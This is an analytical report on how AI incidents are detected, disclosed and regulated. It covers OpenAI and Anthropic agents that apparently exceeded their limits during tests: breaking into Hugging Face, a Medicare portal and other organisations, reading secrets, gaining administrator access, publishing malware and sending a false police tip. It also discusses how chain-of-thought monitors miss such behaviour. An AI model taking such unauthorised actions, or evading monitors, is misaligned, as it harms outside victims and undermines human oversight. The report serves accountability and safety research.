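OpenAI already had monitors that examined a model's chain of thought, meaning the text in which it works through a task, along with its actions. Before the break-in, they covered many training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but not the ExploitGym runs behind the attack. OpenAI now requires them in all tests and reinforcement learning runs in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. (In reinforcement learning, a model learns from rewards for completing tasks.)

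OpenAI has also set itself two time limits. It aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes after a monitor flags worrying activity. The most serious alerts page staff at any hour. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. If staff meet both limits, at most an hour passes between the monitor's flag and the pause. OpenAI is also working on a way to stop tests automatically when nobody answers a page.

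The events of 19 July suggest how valuable these limits could be. The alert came at 12:03 UTC, and responders took more than five and a half hours to begin stopping the tests, at 17:37. At 14:43, the agents read 956 secrets, such as access keys, from a storage service OpenAI used. Over the next two hours or so, they gained administrator access to one of its computing clusters. A pause within an hour of the alert would have prevented both.

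However, both limits start only after a monitor has flagged something, so they do not limit how long a harm can go unnoticed. They also may not have changed the decision of 27 June, because the responders knew that the alert was real and which test had caused it, but misjudged how serious it was. OpenAI is developing rules for which behaviour staff must escalate, including unauthorised coordination between agents in different runs. Those rules might have helped more in June than a shorter deadline.

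### Testing a monitor in hindsight

OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible because the agents had regained internet access about three days before the breach and were soon sending thousands of messages.

The monitor's success on the events OpenAI investigated is weak evidence that it would catch the next incident, because OpenAI had used what it learned from the investigation to improve its monitors' ability to recognise these behaviours. If the tested version includes those improvements, its success is unsurprising. The result doesn't show that the monitor would recognise agents causing harm in a different way.

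OpenAI also does not say how often the monitor raises false alarms. Suppose a test involves 20,000 agents and the monitor pages staff in error over 0.5 per cent of them. Staff would receive 100 false pages, and would have to pause the test whenever they could not dismiss one within 30 minutes. They would soon feel pressure to raise the threshold or to dismiss alerts more readily. Anthropic had a similar problem in training, when its monitors correctly flagged some flawed tasks but reviewers dismissed the flags as false alarms, so the tasks stayed in use longer than they should have.

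Correctly paging staff more than a day earlier would not have guaranteed an earlier stop. OpenAI had received alerts 14 days and 6 days before the break-in. Staff let the test continue after one alert and restarted testing two days after the other.

Anthropic ran a similar test on its own incidents and published a less favourable result. Its new monitors that review a model's reasoning after the fact would have missed one incident, in which Claude had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. That reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing Claude did was causing real harm. These monitors caught the other incidents, and Anthropic's new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour in every incident. This test also relied on hindsight, but the miss shows a weakness that could affect any monitor that gives too much weight to a model's own explanation.

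### Anthropic's searches of old transcripts

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to look for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. The review began on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's statement, and staff had identified three incidents by the next day. Anthropic contacted the three affected organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July.

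The earliest of these incidents happened in April, so Anthropic found it 85 to 114 days later. Anthropic then took three days to contact the organisations and another three to publish. Almost all of the delay came before anyone looked for the incidents, since the search took only about a day to find them. Anthropic had reached two of the organisations by 30 July, and neither had noticed the activity on its own.

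The runs involved lasted between about 10 and 34 hours of active work, so Anthropic would have had time to intervene if it had been watching. But even a fast response can come too late for some harms. In one incident, Claude uploaded a harmful program to a public software registry, whose own security systems removed it after roughly an hour. By then, 15 real systems had downloaded and run it. OpenAI's two limits together also allow up to an hour between a flag and a pause.

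Anthropic published three incidents in July after a large search of transcripts, but the search was incomplete. Anthropic had relied on an AI agent to find the transcripts in which Claude could have reached the internet, and the agent missed a batch. Staff discovered the batch in August while gathering transcripts for METR, and found a fourth incident in it. The incident involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in January and had gone unnoticed for 182 to 242 days.

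Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, roughly 3,400 times as many, including training runs and many tests unrelated to cybersecurity. An initial scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, selected 9.2 million transcripts (about 1.9 per cent), which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

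This is good evidence that Anthropic had few break-ins on that scale, but it doesn't show there were none. The first stage would have missed any harmful transcript that lacked the signs it looked for. Finding the four known incidents again is also a fairly easy test, because Anthropic knew what they looked like when it designed the search. The evidence doesn't cover less serious harm, such as the false tip to the Philadelphia police.

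Before July, Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of its test transcripts, and only after the runs had ended. The four incidents involved seven runs. Anthropic does not give its sampling rate, so the rates used here are illustrative. If a company reviewed a random 1 per cent of its transcripts, it would have about a 7 per cent chance of including at least one of those seven. At 10 per cent, the chance would rise to about 52 per cent, but the company would still have a 90 per cent chance of missing any incident confined to a single run. Occasional sampling can therefore leave a rare harm unnoticed for months.

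Anthropic staff found the first three incidents because OpenAI had published, and the fourth because they were preparing material for METR, not because Anthropic's own monitoring had alerted them. Publishing by one developer can therefore shorten the detection delay at another. If OpenAI had waited to publish until its full report was ready on 26 August, Anthropic might well have started looking a month later than it did.

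On 30 July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure in how its models behave. It later concluded that Claude had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed. Anthropic attributes this mistake and its reliance on the faster search partly to its wish to disclose the incidents quickly. Disclosing quickly was still the better choice, because the affected organisations needed to know about the break-ins whatever had caused them.

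METR has agreed to investigate all four incidents, initially for eight weeks. It will have access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it. This access is broader than what OpenAI gave for the Hugging Face investigation, so METR may be able to say more about why Anthropic did not notice sooner.

### Discoveries by outsiders

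Other outsiders have found harmful agent activity without starting from the developer's records. On 4 August, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. The institute ran the test and had deliberately given the model internet access, so it had its own record of what happened.

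Transluce, the research lab that reported the attempts to hack the website of Library and Archives Canada, could not confidently link them to OpenAI. The first attempt came on 28 May, two days after OpenAI's agents are known to have reached the internet, which is a reason to check for a connection but does not establish one.

An outside researcher may be able to show that something automated attacked a website, but not who was running it. OpenAI and Hugging Face could connect their cases within about a day of OpenAI's alert because each held records that the other could check. Transluce had no comparable access to OpenAI's transcripts. Unless a developer searches its own records for the same website and date, an outsider's discovery can remain unconfirmed for months, even if the developer already has the evidence.

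## Deadlines for telling authorities and affected people

In 2026, OpenAI took about a month to tell the Australian government about a break-in that its security team had already written up. The prime minister called this far too long, but probably no AI law required the company to report it sooner.

### The Medicare portal

Services Australia, the agency that runs Australia's public health insurance scheme, Medicare, publishes figures on billing and the cost of medicines through a statistics portal. On 18 June 2026 (early on 19 June in Australia), an internal OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicine. The agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then hacked into the Medicare portal and retrieved both public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside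 OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the incident from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released in November.

OpenAI later told the agency that the agent had read parts of the portal's program files and settings and created a small test file on the server. The company found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor".

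| Date in Australia, 2026 | Event | Days since the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August or earlier | OpenAI's security team records the break-in | At most 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Agency staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the security flaw | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the case | 92 |
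| 24 September | The government tells the public | 97 |

OpenAI found the break-in while searching billions of agent runs, in a review it began after the Hugging Face attack. In the Philadelphia case, nearly all of the delay came before Anthropic knew about the tip. In this case, at least 29 of the 83 days came after OpenAI had recorded the break-in. The company may have been checking other results from the search, but it could have sent a short warning about this one.

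The way OpenAI sent the warning added to the delay. It wrote at 2:42 a.m. to an address that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public, and described the matter as a "security vulnerability". Staff saw the message about 35 hours later, in a daily check of the inbox. OpenAI did explain in the email that its model had used the flaw, and offered a briefing and evidence, so the agency also bears some responsibility for the nine days the warning took to reach the prime minister's office. The government had also failed to detect the break-in, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, wanted the investigation to find out why.

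Albanese complained to OpenAI's chief executive about the delay and the use of a public mailbox, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*. In October, OpenAI called its response "not good enough".

### What the laws require

The table compares two sets of European rules with laws in California and New York. A high-risk system is one used in a sensitive area such as hiring or policing, or as a safety part of certain products. Frontier models are the largest general-purpose models. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training.

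| | EU AI Act, Article 73 | EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Providers of high-risk systems | Companies that signed the Code and offer the most capable models | Developers of frontier models | Large developers of frontier models |
| What counts | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental-rights law | The same harms, plus serious cybersecurity breaches | Death or injury from loss of control or from stolen or altered weights; catastrophic harm; some deception of the developer by a model | Largely the same as California |
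| What starts the clock | The provider, or sometimes the business using the system, becomes aware | The company becomes aware that its model was involved | The developer discovers the incident | The developer determines that an incident occurred |
| Deadline | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure | The same, with 5 days for a cybersecurity breach | 15 days; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
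| Who receives the report | National market surveillance authority | EU AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Penalty | Set by member states | None under the Code; up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, under the Act | Up to $1 million per violation, for large developers | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
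| Applies in December 2026 | Not in practice | Yes | Yes | No, from 1 January 2027 |

The description of when New York's deadline starts to run is based on the governor's announcement of the law. Under the bill that legislators had passed earlier in 2025, it could start sooner, because it also ran from when a developer had facts supporting a reasonable belief that an incident had occurred.

An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the EU's rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, so Article 73 applies to few systems until then. The Code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with a separate, binding part of the Act. That part requires providers of the most capable models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". A company that has not signed the Code therefore still has to report, but has no fixed deadline.

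Illinois also has a law, SB 315. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), a law firm's briefing, describes a wave of state laws on incident reporting and singles out Illinois for requiring safety audits. China's deadline is vaguer. Companies that detect misuse of generative AI must inform the authorities "promptly", according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025).

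Incident reports do not automatically become public under the European rules or in California. Mint's *California enacts AI safety law targeting tech giants* reports the bill sponsor's claim that SB 53 requires public disclosure, whereas the EU Act relies on private disclosure to agencies. That contrast applies to the safety plans that companies must publish, but SB 53 exempts incident reports from the state's public records law. The public gets an anonymised summary of those reports once a year, starting in 2027.

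No rule in the table requires a developer to tell the people or organisations it has harmed. Data protection law sometimes fills part of this gap. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, an organisation must tell the regulator about a breach of personal data within 72 hours of learning about it, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. It must also tell the people concerned if the risk to them is high. But these duties fall on the organisation responsible for the data, usually the one that an agent broke into. If that organisation has not noticed the break-in, it cannot warn anyone until the AI developer contacts it.

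### A death and a minor break-in

Adam Raine, the California teenager who talked to ChatGPT about suicide, died in April 2025, before SB 53 existed. If the same thing happened in California in December 2026, SB 53 would probably not require a report. The law defines catastrophic harm as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A death also counts if it results from loss of control of a model, but a chatbot giving a user dangerous answers probably doesn't count as loss of control. New York's law, once it applies, would probably not require a report either.

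If a similar death happened in the EU, the Code would probably require a report, because it covers deaths to which a model contributed indirectly. The company would have ten days to report after learning that its model was involved. Raine's parents sued in August, about four months after he died. If a company first learned of such a death from a lawsuit filed that late, it could report ten days later and still meet the deadline.

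The Medicare break-in did little damage, so it would not qualify under the California or New York definitions either. It is debatable whether the Code covers it. The Code counts cyberattacks as serious cybersecurity breaches, which must be reported within five days, and that deadline would have passed by 17 August. But an attack on an old statistics server may not be serious enough. It is also unclear whether European rules apply to an internal model that attacked an Australian website. Even if they do, the report would have gone to the EU's AI Office rather than to Australia.

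The narrow American definitions can exclude bigger cases too. Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) notes that state laws do not cover what happened at Hugging Face. Press summaries can make these laws sound broader than they are. Mint, for example, lists "loss of model control" among the incidents companies must report in California, but the statute counts it only if someone dies or is injured.

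The definition that best fits the Medicare case comes from voluntary guidance that the US National Security Agency, the standards body NIST and the cybersecurity agency CISA published on 16 October 2026. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, a "control incident" occurs when an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that compromise its operator's limits or human oversight. The agent doesn't have to harm anyone outside the company. The guidance also covers near-misses, which created a foreseeable risk of an incident but did not become one. It excludes cases in which an outsider tricked the agent with hidden instructions, so it can't replace rules on misuse.

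### Clocks that start at discovery

A deadline that starts at discovery doesn't limit how long detection takes. Suppose two developers' agents each cause the same reportable harm on the same day, and the law allows 15 days from discovery. The first developer reviews its transcripts, finds the harm on day 5 and reports it on day 21, one day late. The second never reviews its transcripts, learns of the harm from a newspaper on day 200 and reports it on day 210, within its deadline. Only the first can be fined for lateness, even though it told the authority 189 days sooner.

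This gives developers a reason not to search their records, because they may have to report what they find. New York's trigger, as the governor described it, could further weaken the incentive to search, because the time a developer takes to confirm an incident would not count toward the deadline either. A warning could wait in a queue for six weeks before anyone decided that it described an incident, and the 72 hours would start only then.

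Even if a law had covered the false tip in the Philadelphia case, the 72 days before Anthropic found it would not have counted toward a reporting deadline. At most, the deadline would have applied to the nine days between the discovery and the call to the police.

The usual reply is that other duties can require a developer to look for incidents. The EU Code goes furthest, with signatories agreeing to monitor their models after release and look for serious incidents in sources such as police reports, news stories and social media. Article 72 of the AI Act will also require providers of high-risk systems to monitor those systems once the rules apply.

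California's duty is weaker. A large developer must publish a safety framework that explains, among other things, how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. The state can fine a developer for not following its framework, but the developer writes the framework itself. A developer that promised to review 1 per cent of its test transcripts could therefore leave the rest unread without breaking its promise.

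The audits in Illinois could help if the auditors look for harm that a developer has missed, for example by reviewing a random sample of its transcripts. An audit that only checks whether the developer followed its own procedures would miss any cases that those procedures miss. In the White House accord signed in September 2026, six US companies also promised to hire external auditors, but Crowell & Moring describe that promise as voluntary.

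A court may hold a company responsible for a harm that reasonable care would have revealed, so companies have a good reason to monitor. But monitoring also produces records of what staff knew and when. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, points out that a candid report is as useful to someone suing the company as to someone trying to prevent the next incident. A company's lawyers may therefore prefer that staff write less down.

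Changing when the deadline starts to run would be a better solution. US health privacy rules treat a data breach as discovered on the first day when the organisation knew of it or would have known with reasonable diligence. Under a similar rule, the second developer in the example could not justify a late report by saying that it learned of the harm from a newspaper. Courts or regulators would have to decide how much searching is reasonable, which is difficult when a company has hundreds of millions of transcripts. But they could start with easy cases, such as an alert that staff had already received.

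### The White House demand for immediate disclosure

In response to Anthropic's October disclosures, which covered the visa applications and the false tip, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force said that AI developers must disclose incidents immediately and move quickly to remedy any harm. (The administration calls AI "super intelligence.") According to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*, which relays accounts by Anadolu and Axios, the Force called this a national security duty rather than a voluntary step.

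The demand has no clear legal basis. Axios reported in September that Congress had not passed a law defining an AI incident or how companies should report one. President Donald Trump announced the Force only on 4 October, and the accord that companies signed in September is not binding. In late October, Congress was still considering the FRONTIER Act, a bill on frontier AI.

UA.News adds that accounts of the statement mention no sanctions and no way of checking compliance. The word "immediately" also needs a starting point. In the Philadelphia case, Anthropic could count the time from the end of its technical review rather than from the day it found the tip.

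The Force's leaders nevertheless warned that "delayed notification" would not be tolerated (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Its chair, Jay Clayton, has said that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) or the Justice Department would deal with wrongdoing (CNA, *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*). Those agencies enforce existing laws, so they might be able to act against a company that misled its customers about an incident, but it is harder to see how they could punish lateness alone when no federal law sets a deadline.

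The Force held its first meeting on 15 October and adopted a charter that gives it 120 days, until 12 February 2027. It asked one of its leaders, the defence official Emil Michael, to design a system for companies to give the government "early warnings and systemized notifications" of breaches, hacks and similar problems. According to a White House account cited in NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*, the Force did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting. The agencies' guidance on control incidents came out the day after the meeting.

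On 5 November, the Justice Department announced its own task force, which will coordinate the department's AI cases, advise on legislation and serve as the main contact for the Super Intelligence Force, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*. On 3 December, officials met companies that had signed the accord. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of 2026 and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. The commitments CNA lists do not include a deadline for reporting an incident.

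### Early warnings and complete reports

The Medicare case shows why a quick, incomplete report can be useful. Services Australia was already working on fixes by 14 September, four days after the email arrived. If OpenAI had written on 12 August, that work could have started about a month sooner. During that month, anyone else who found the same flaw could have used it. The agency could start repairing the server without knowing why the agent had attacked the portal or what else OpenAI's search would find.

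However, a developer that reports every suspicion would waste a lot of other people's time. Suppose a search of old transcripts finds 1,000 possible break-ins, of which 20 are real, and each organisation that receives a warning spends three working days investigating. Immediate warnings would waste 2,940 working days at the other 980 organisations. If the developer first spent two days on checks that removed 900 of the false alarms, the wasted effort would fall to 240 working days, which is a good reason to wait two days but not a month.

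Early accounts can also be wrong, sometimes because they are too reassuring. When Australia announced the case, Marles said that the agent's visits to other government websites appeared to be "entirely normal". The documents released in November describe the failed attempt to get non-public data from one of those websites, the Institute of Health and Welfare's. But if the government had waited for every fact, the public would have heard nothing for another two months.

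The European rules let companies report in stages to avoid this choice. Article 73 allows an incomplete first report. Under the Code, a company updates its first report at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and submits a final report within 60 days of resolving it. Authorities have to treat the first report as provisional, because if they punish companies for honest mistakes in early reports, companies will wait until they are certain before reporting.

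Punishment can discourage reporting. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) examines reporting in nine American industries, including aviation and nuclear power. It found that few systems try both to learn from incidents and hold companies accountable, because a company that fears a fine is less likely to volunteer information. In aviation, NASA runs a confidential reporting system on behalf of the regulator. NASA has no power over airlines, and it can keep reporters anonymous and offer them some legal protection.

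Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, found that voluntary reporting in healthcare missed many incidents and produced data that were hard to compare. They recommend mandatory reports for some incidents, voluntary reports for others, and a channel for reports from the public, with an independent body to investigate the most significant cases.

For AI, this would mean a short mandatory warning for serious harm and a confidential channel for near-misses. The White House's plans do not yet clearly separate the two. NIST, which is not a regulator, could receive near-miss reports much as NASA does. But companies are also supposed to send early warnings through the system that Michael is building for the Super Intelligence Force. Andrew Ferguson, another of the Force's leaders, chairs the FTC and runs the Force's law enforcement committee. Before reporting a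 near-miss there, a company would have to consider that it might be giving evidence to the people who could later bring a case against it.

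## How cases reach the public record

The public may hear nothing about a case even when a developer reports it to an authority on time, because neither California nor the EU automatically publishes such reports. Outsiders therefore rely largely on what developers choose to publish and what journalists find.

### Routes to publication

Developers publish many of their misuse cases in threat reports, each describing several operations the developer stopped over some months. A developer can also publish a case separately, as Anthropic did with the espionage campaign of 2025. A system card describes how a new model performed in tests, so an incident included in one usually appears there only when the model launches. Anthropic's risk reports, which came out six months apart in 2026, assess the overall danger from its models and sometimes correct an earlier claim. Transparency pages give totals,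 such as the number of child-abuse reports Anthropic made in half a year, without describing individual cases.

OpenAI began publishing threat reports in February 2024. It had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks by the October 2025 report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). Google analysed misuse of its Gemini models in January 2025 and updated that work in November with *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025), named after its threat intelligence group. The table lists the main reports from all three companies since the start of 2025.

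| Developer | Issued | Period or cases covered, where known | Time since previous issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | March 2025 | – | – |
| Anthropic | August 2025 | Cases including a data-extortion campaign | About 5 months |
| Anthropic | 13 November 2025 | One espionage campaign, detected in mid-September | About 3 months |
| Anthropic | 10 September 2026 | Operations disrupted from December 2025 to August 2026 | 301 days |
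| OpenAI | 21 February 2025 | – | – |
| OpenAI | 5 June 2025 | Ten cases from about three months | 104 days |
| OpenAI | 7 October 2025 | – | 124 days |
| OpenAI | 25 February 2026 | Cases including romance scams and covert influence operations | 141 days |
| OpenAI | 10 June 2026 | Two groups of accounts, probably from China | 105 days |
| Google | January 2025 | – | – |
| Google | 5 November 2025 | Changes over the previous year | 9 to 10 months |
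| Google | 12 February 2026 | October to December 2025 | 99 days |
| Google | 11 May 2026 | Since the February issue | 88 days |
| Google | 8 September 2026 | Since the May issue | 120 days |
| Google | 16 November 2026 | – | 69 days |

OpenAI moved towards smaller disclosures during 2026. After the June report on two groups of accounts, it published a case about a Cambodian scam network, which *OpenAI reveals how criminals used ChatGPT to run scams* (Help Net Security, 2026) covered on 3 August. Later that month, OpenAI disclosed a Russian influence operation (Paganini, 2026, *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation*). On 8 October, it disclosed two more operations, one Russian and one Iranian.

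Publishing cases separately does not guarantee that they come out quickly. In the Russian case disclosed in October, the operators claimed to have used a fake official email address in May, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). If they did, the case was published between 130 and 160 days later. Business Today's *OpenAI bans Russian and Iranian accounts over AI powered fake news campaigns* reports that OpenAI gave the case the highest rating of any influence operation it has disrupted. Without the date of the ban, we can't tell how much of the delay came from finding the accounts and how much from preparing the disclosure.

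### How much delay batching adds

If a developer confirms cases at an even rate and publishes them all in a report every L months, the average wait between confirmation and publication is L/2 months. Waits range from almost zero, for a case confirmed just before a report, to almost L months, for a case confirmed just after one.

Anthropic's September 2026 report covers disruptions over nine calendar months, or 274 days, and was published 10 days after that period ended. If the disruptions were spread evenly, they occurred an average of 137 days before the period ended and 147 days, or nearly five months, before publication. The shortest possible delay was 10 days and the longest was 283. For accounts that Anthropic banned in May, for example, the delay was between 102 and 132 days.

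Cases probably did not arrive evenly. If the rate at which Anthropic disrupted operations doubled steadily over the period, more disruptions would fall near the end and the average wait would drop to about 132 days. But these figures start from the disruption, because that is what Anthropic's dates refer to, so the publication delay was longer for any case Anthropic confirmed some time before stopping it.

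With quarterly reports and the same 10 days of preparation, the average delay would fall from 147 days to about 56. But preparation can take much longer. Google published its February 2026 report 43 days after the end of the quarter it covered, adding nearly as much delay as the average wait of about 46 days for the quarter to end. CyberInsider calls Google's September report the third-quarter edition but describes a second-quarter intrusion included in it, which must have been at least 70 days old when the report came out.

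Cases wait longer on average to be published when reports come out irregularly than when the same number of reports are evenly spaced. Anthropic's four reports came out roughly 5, 3 and 10 months apart. If the gaps had all been 6 months, the average wait would have been 3 months. But more than half of the time fell within the 10-month gap, when cases waited 5 months on average. Weighting each gap by its length gives an average wait of about 3.7 months.

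Some cases may also never appear in the reports. The November 2025 report dealt with a single campaign, and the next covered disruptions from December onward. Other operations that Anthropic stopped in the autumn of 2025 therefore seem to appear in neither. Its separate analysis of 832 banned accounts covers those months, but only for cyber misuse and mostly as statistics.

Part of what Anthropic published in September was already public. Anthropic notes that Microsoft had described one of the Russian espionage group's methods, delivering malware through hotel Wi-Fi systems, in July 2026. US security agencies had also accused six Chinese AI companies of copying American models, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic 揭 7 大 Claude 濫用類別 由網絡攻擊到導彈研發* (2026). For a hotel trying to protect its guests, the date of Microsoft's publication mattered more than the date of Anthropic's report. A study that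 measured only the developer's publication delay would not account for such earlier disclosures.

Publishing cases together can reveal patterns across them. By comparing cases, Anthropic showed that a way of running attacks it had seen in one suspected state campaign in 2025 had since spread to criminals and lone individuals. Publishing in batches also need not delay warnings to victims, and Anthropic says it shared intelligence with authorities and industry partners where appropriate. But others have to wait for the report, such as staff at a small AI company who might have recognised the same attacker among their own customers. A developer could publish a short notice of each case soon after confirming it and save the comparison for a later report.

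### Why developers hold cases back

Publishing during an active investigation can warn the attackers, who may then delete evidence or move to new accounts. This is a good reason to wait while investigators are still tracing a group, but a weaker one once the developer has banned the accounts, because by then the attackers know they have been noticed.

Other attackers can also learn from a public report. In May 2026, Google described criminals who had probably used AI to find a previously unknown flaw in a popular administration tool, which let them get around its second login check. Google says it worked with the tool's supplier to disclose the flaw responsibly. If it had published the details before users could install a fix, other attackers might have used them. This risk justifies delaying a report until the fix is available, and often shortening the description after that.

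Victims may ask a developer not to disclose a case, perhaps because they are still repairing their systems or fear losing customers. The developer may still be able to publish the case without naming them. Anthropic's September report, for example, refers to some victims only as "an airline" or "an energy company". A victim's wish for privacy usually justifies withholding its name, but seldom the whole case.

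The people accused may need protection too. In its biology cases, Anthropic withheld the names of institutions and countries and most details of the pathogens. According to unwire.hk, the company said that those involved were working scientists and that it could not establish that they meant harm. Naming them wrongly could have ruined their careers.

Legal advice is probably one of the stronger influences on what companies publish. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) shares Hoefer's concern that a written record of harm can become evidence in a lawsuit, because someone suing for damages has to show that harm occurred. He cites a March 2026 trial in which a jury found Meta and Google liable for social media addiction, with about 2,000 similar lawsuits pending the outcome. McGregor founded the AI Incident Database and so has an interest in persuading companies to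 share more, but his account of their incentives is convincing.

Companies readily say that they delayed disclosure to finish a technical review, as Anthropic did in the Philadelphia case, or to give a supplier time to fix a flaw. They have little reason to say that their lawyers advised silence or that a case would embarrass them, so outsiders mostly have to infer those motives. Concern for reputation can also favor publication. A threat report about foreign spies makes the developer look vigilant, so it may be easier to get approved than a report about the developer's own agents breaking into a company.

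### Missing dates, indicators and totals

Critics of threat reports want to know when each case began and ended, what technical evidence others can use, and how the published cases relate to all the misuse a company finds.

Dates are the weakest part of the public record. Anthropic's September report gives no case a full set of dates, and even the overall period is vague. The introduction refers to "the past eight months" and the section on cyber operations to "the past six months", although both also give the range December 2025 to August 2026. Publishing the month of a ban or the number of weeks an operation lasted would tell an attacker very little. Developers may have reason to withhold the exact day an account was flagged, since it could show attackers which action had exposed them.

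Technical indicators are details, such as web addresses or fingerprints of malicious files, that security staff can search for in their own systems. The criticism is less fair to Anthropic's latest report on this point. *AI in the Crosshairs* (Maier, 2026) credits the report with concrete indicators for each case, and Anthropic names the malware that the Russian espionage group used.

However, indicators lose value quickly. That group had AI agents rebuild its malware whenever a security product detected it, so the fingerprint of a version from March might match nothing by September. Google's September report describes an attacker who built and launched a large operation to steal login details in less than six hours. Someone who works that fast can replace a blocked web address before a quarterly report appears. Batching therefore reduces the value of indicators more than the value of general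 lessons about how attackers work. A developer can limit this loss by sending indicators to security companies privately as it finds them, though smaller organisations may not receive them.

The third complaint is about denominators, the totals needed to interpret a number of cases. OpenAI's 40 networks over about 20 months could reflect a small amount of misuse or a small team of investigators. If a company described 10 cases one year and 20 the next, misuse might have doubled, but so might the number of users or the budget for finding misuse. Anthropic has in effect replied that its case studies are not a representative sample. That is a good reason not to divide its 40 or so operations by its number of users, but it doesn't explain why the company couldn't also publish the total number of operations it investigated. The analysis of 832 accounts shows that the company can count bans in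 at least one category.

Maier also discusses the limits of threat intelligence that a company produces about itself. The developer decides what to investigate, which cases to publish and how to describe its own response, and outsiders can rarely check any of this against the original conversations.

### The AI Incident Database

Independent databases are meant to build a public record without depending on developers. The best known is the AI Incident Database, which grew out of work McGregor began in late 2018, inspired by how aviation learns from accidents. The Responsible AI Collaborative, a non-profit, maintains it.

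The AI Incident Database draws mostly on news reports. As Booth (2026) explains in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, people submit reports of AI-related events, and the database combines reports about the same event into one entry. Human editors decide whether a report describes an incident, which they define broadly as "an alleged harm or near harm event" involving an AI system. If the event already has an entry, they add the report to it. Otherwise, they create a new entry. Problems that could cause harm but have not yet done so go into a separate category. In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) counted more than 750 incidents supported by over 3,000 reports, or about four per incident.

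Merging reports of the same event prevents a famous case from counting once for every newspaper that covered it, but it hides differences in scale. Grok's roughly three million sexualised images could become a single entry, and so could one false tip to the police. Editors also have to decide when two similar events are the same incident. They proposed the term "variant" for an event with the same cause, a similar harm and the same AI system as a known incident. Without such a category, they would face thousands of nearly identical entries every time a popular chatbot made a common mistake.

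Each entry has a date for the incident, and each attached report keeps its own publication date. For the false tip in Philadelphia, the incident date would be 18 July and the first news stories would be dated 9 October 2026. The incident date is often less clear. Paeth and colleagues give the example of the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which officials wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Nobody knows exactly when the faulty part of the algorithm came into use, and the harm continued long after the accusations because some children went into foster care. Influence operations are also hard to date, because journalists often combine many separate acts into one story about a long campaign.

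### The OECD monitor

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a second large collection, the AI Incidents Monitor. It also works from public reports but relies much more on software, which selects news articles about AI harm and groups those that seem to concern the same event. This lets it cover far more news than a small group of editors could read. However, mistakes can get through, as in the entry that described all of Grok's sexualised images as non-consensual.

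The monitor builds its entries from news articles, so researchers should treat an entry's date as the date of press coverage. That date may be close to the incident date for a car crash but months later for a harm that a developer found in old transcripts. The choice of date can change a trend. A chart by incident date would add the Philadelphia tip to July's total more than two months after that total first looked complete, while a chart by press date would add it to October's.

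No one appears to have published an estimate of the usual lag between an incident and its appearance in either collection. Researchers could estimate part of the lag for the AI Incident Database by comparing each incident's date with the date of its earliest attached report. To estimate the rest, they would need to know when an editor added the entry, since it can take weeks for someone to submit a story and longer for someone to review it.

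### Why recorded incidents can rise

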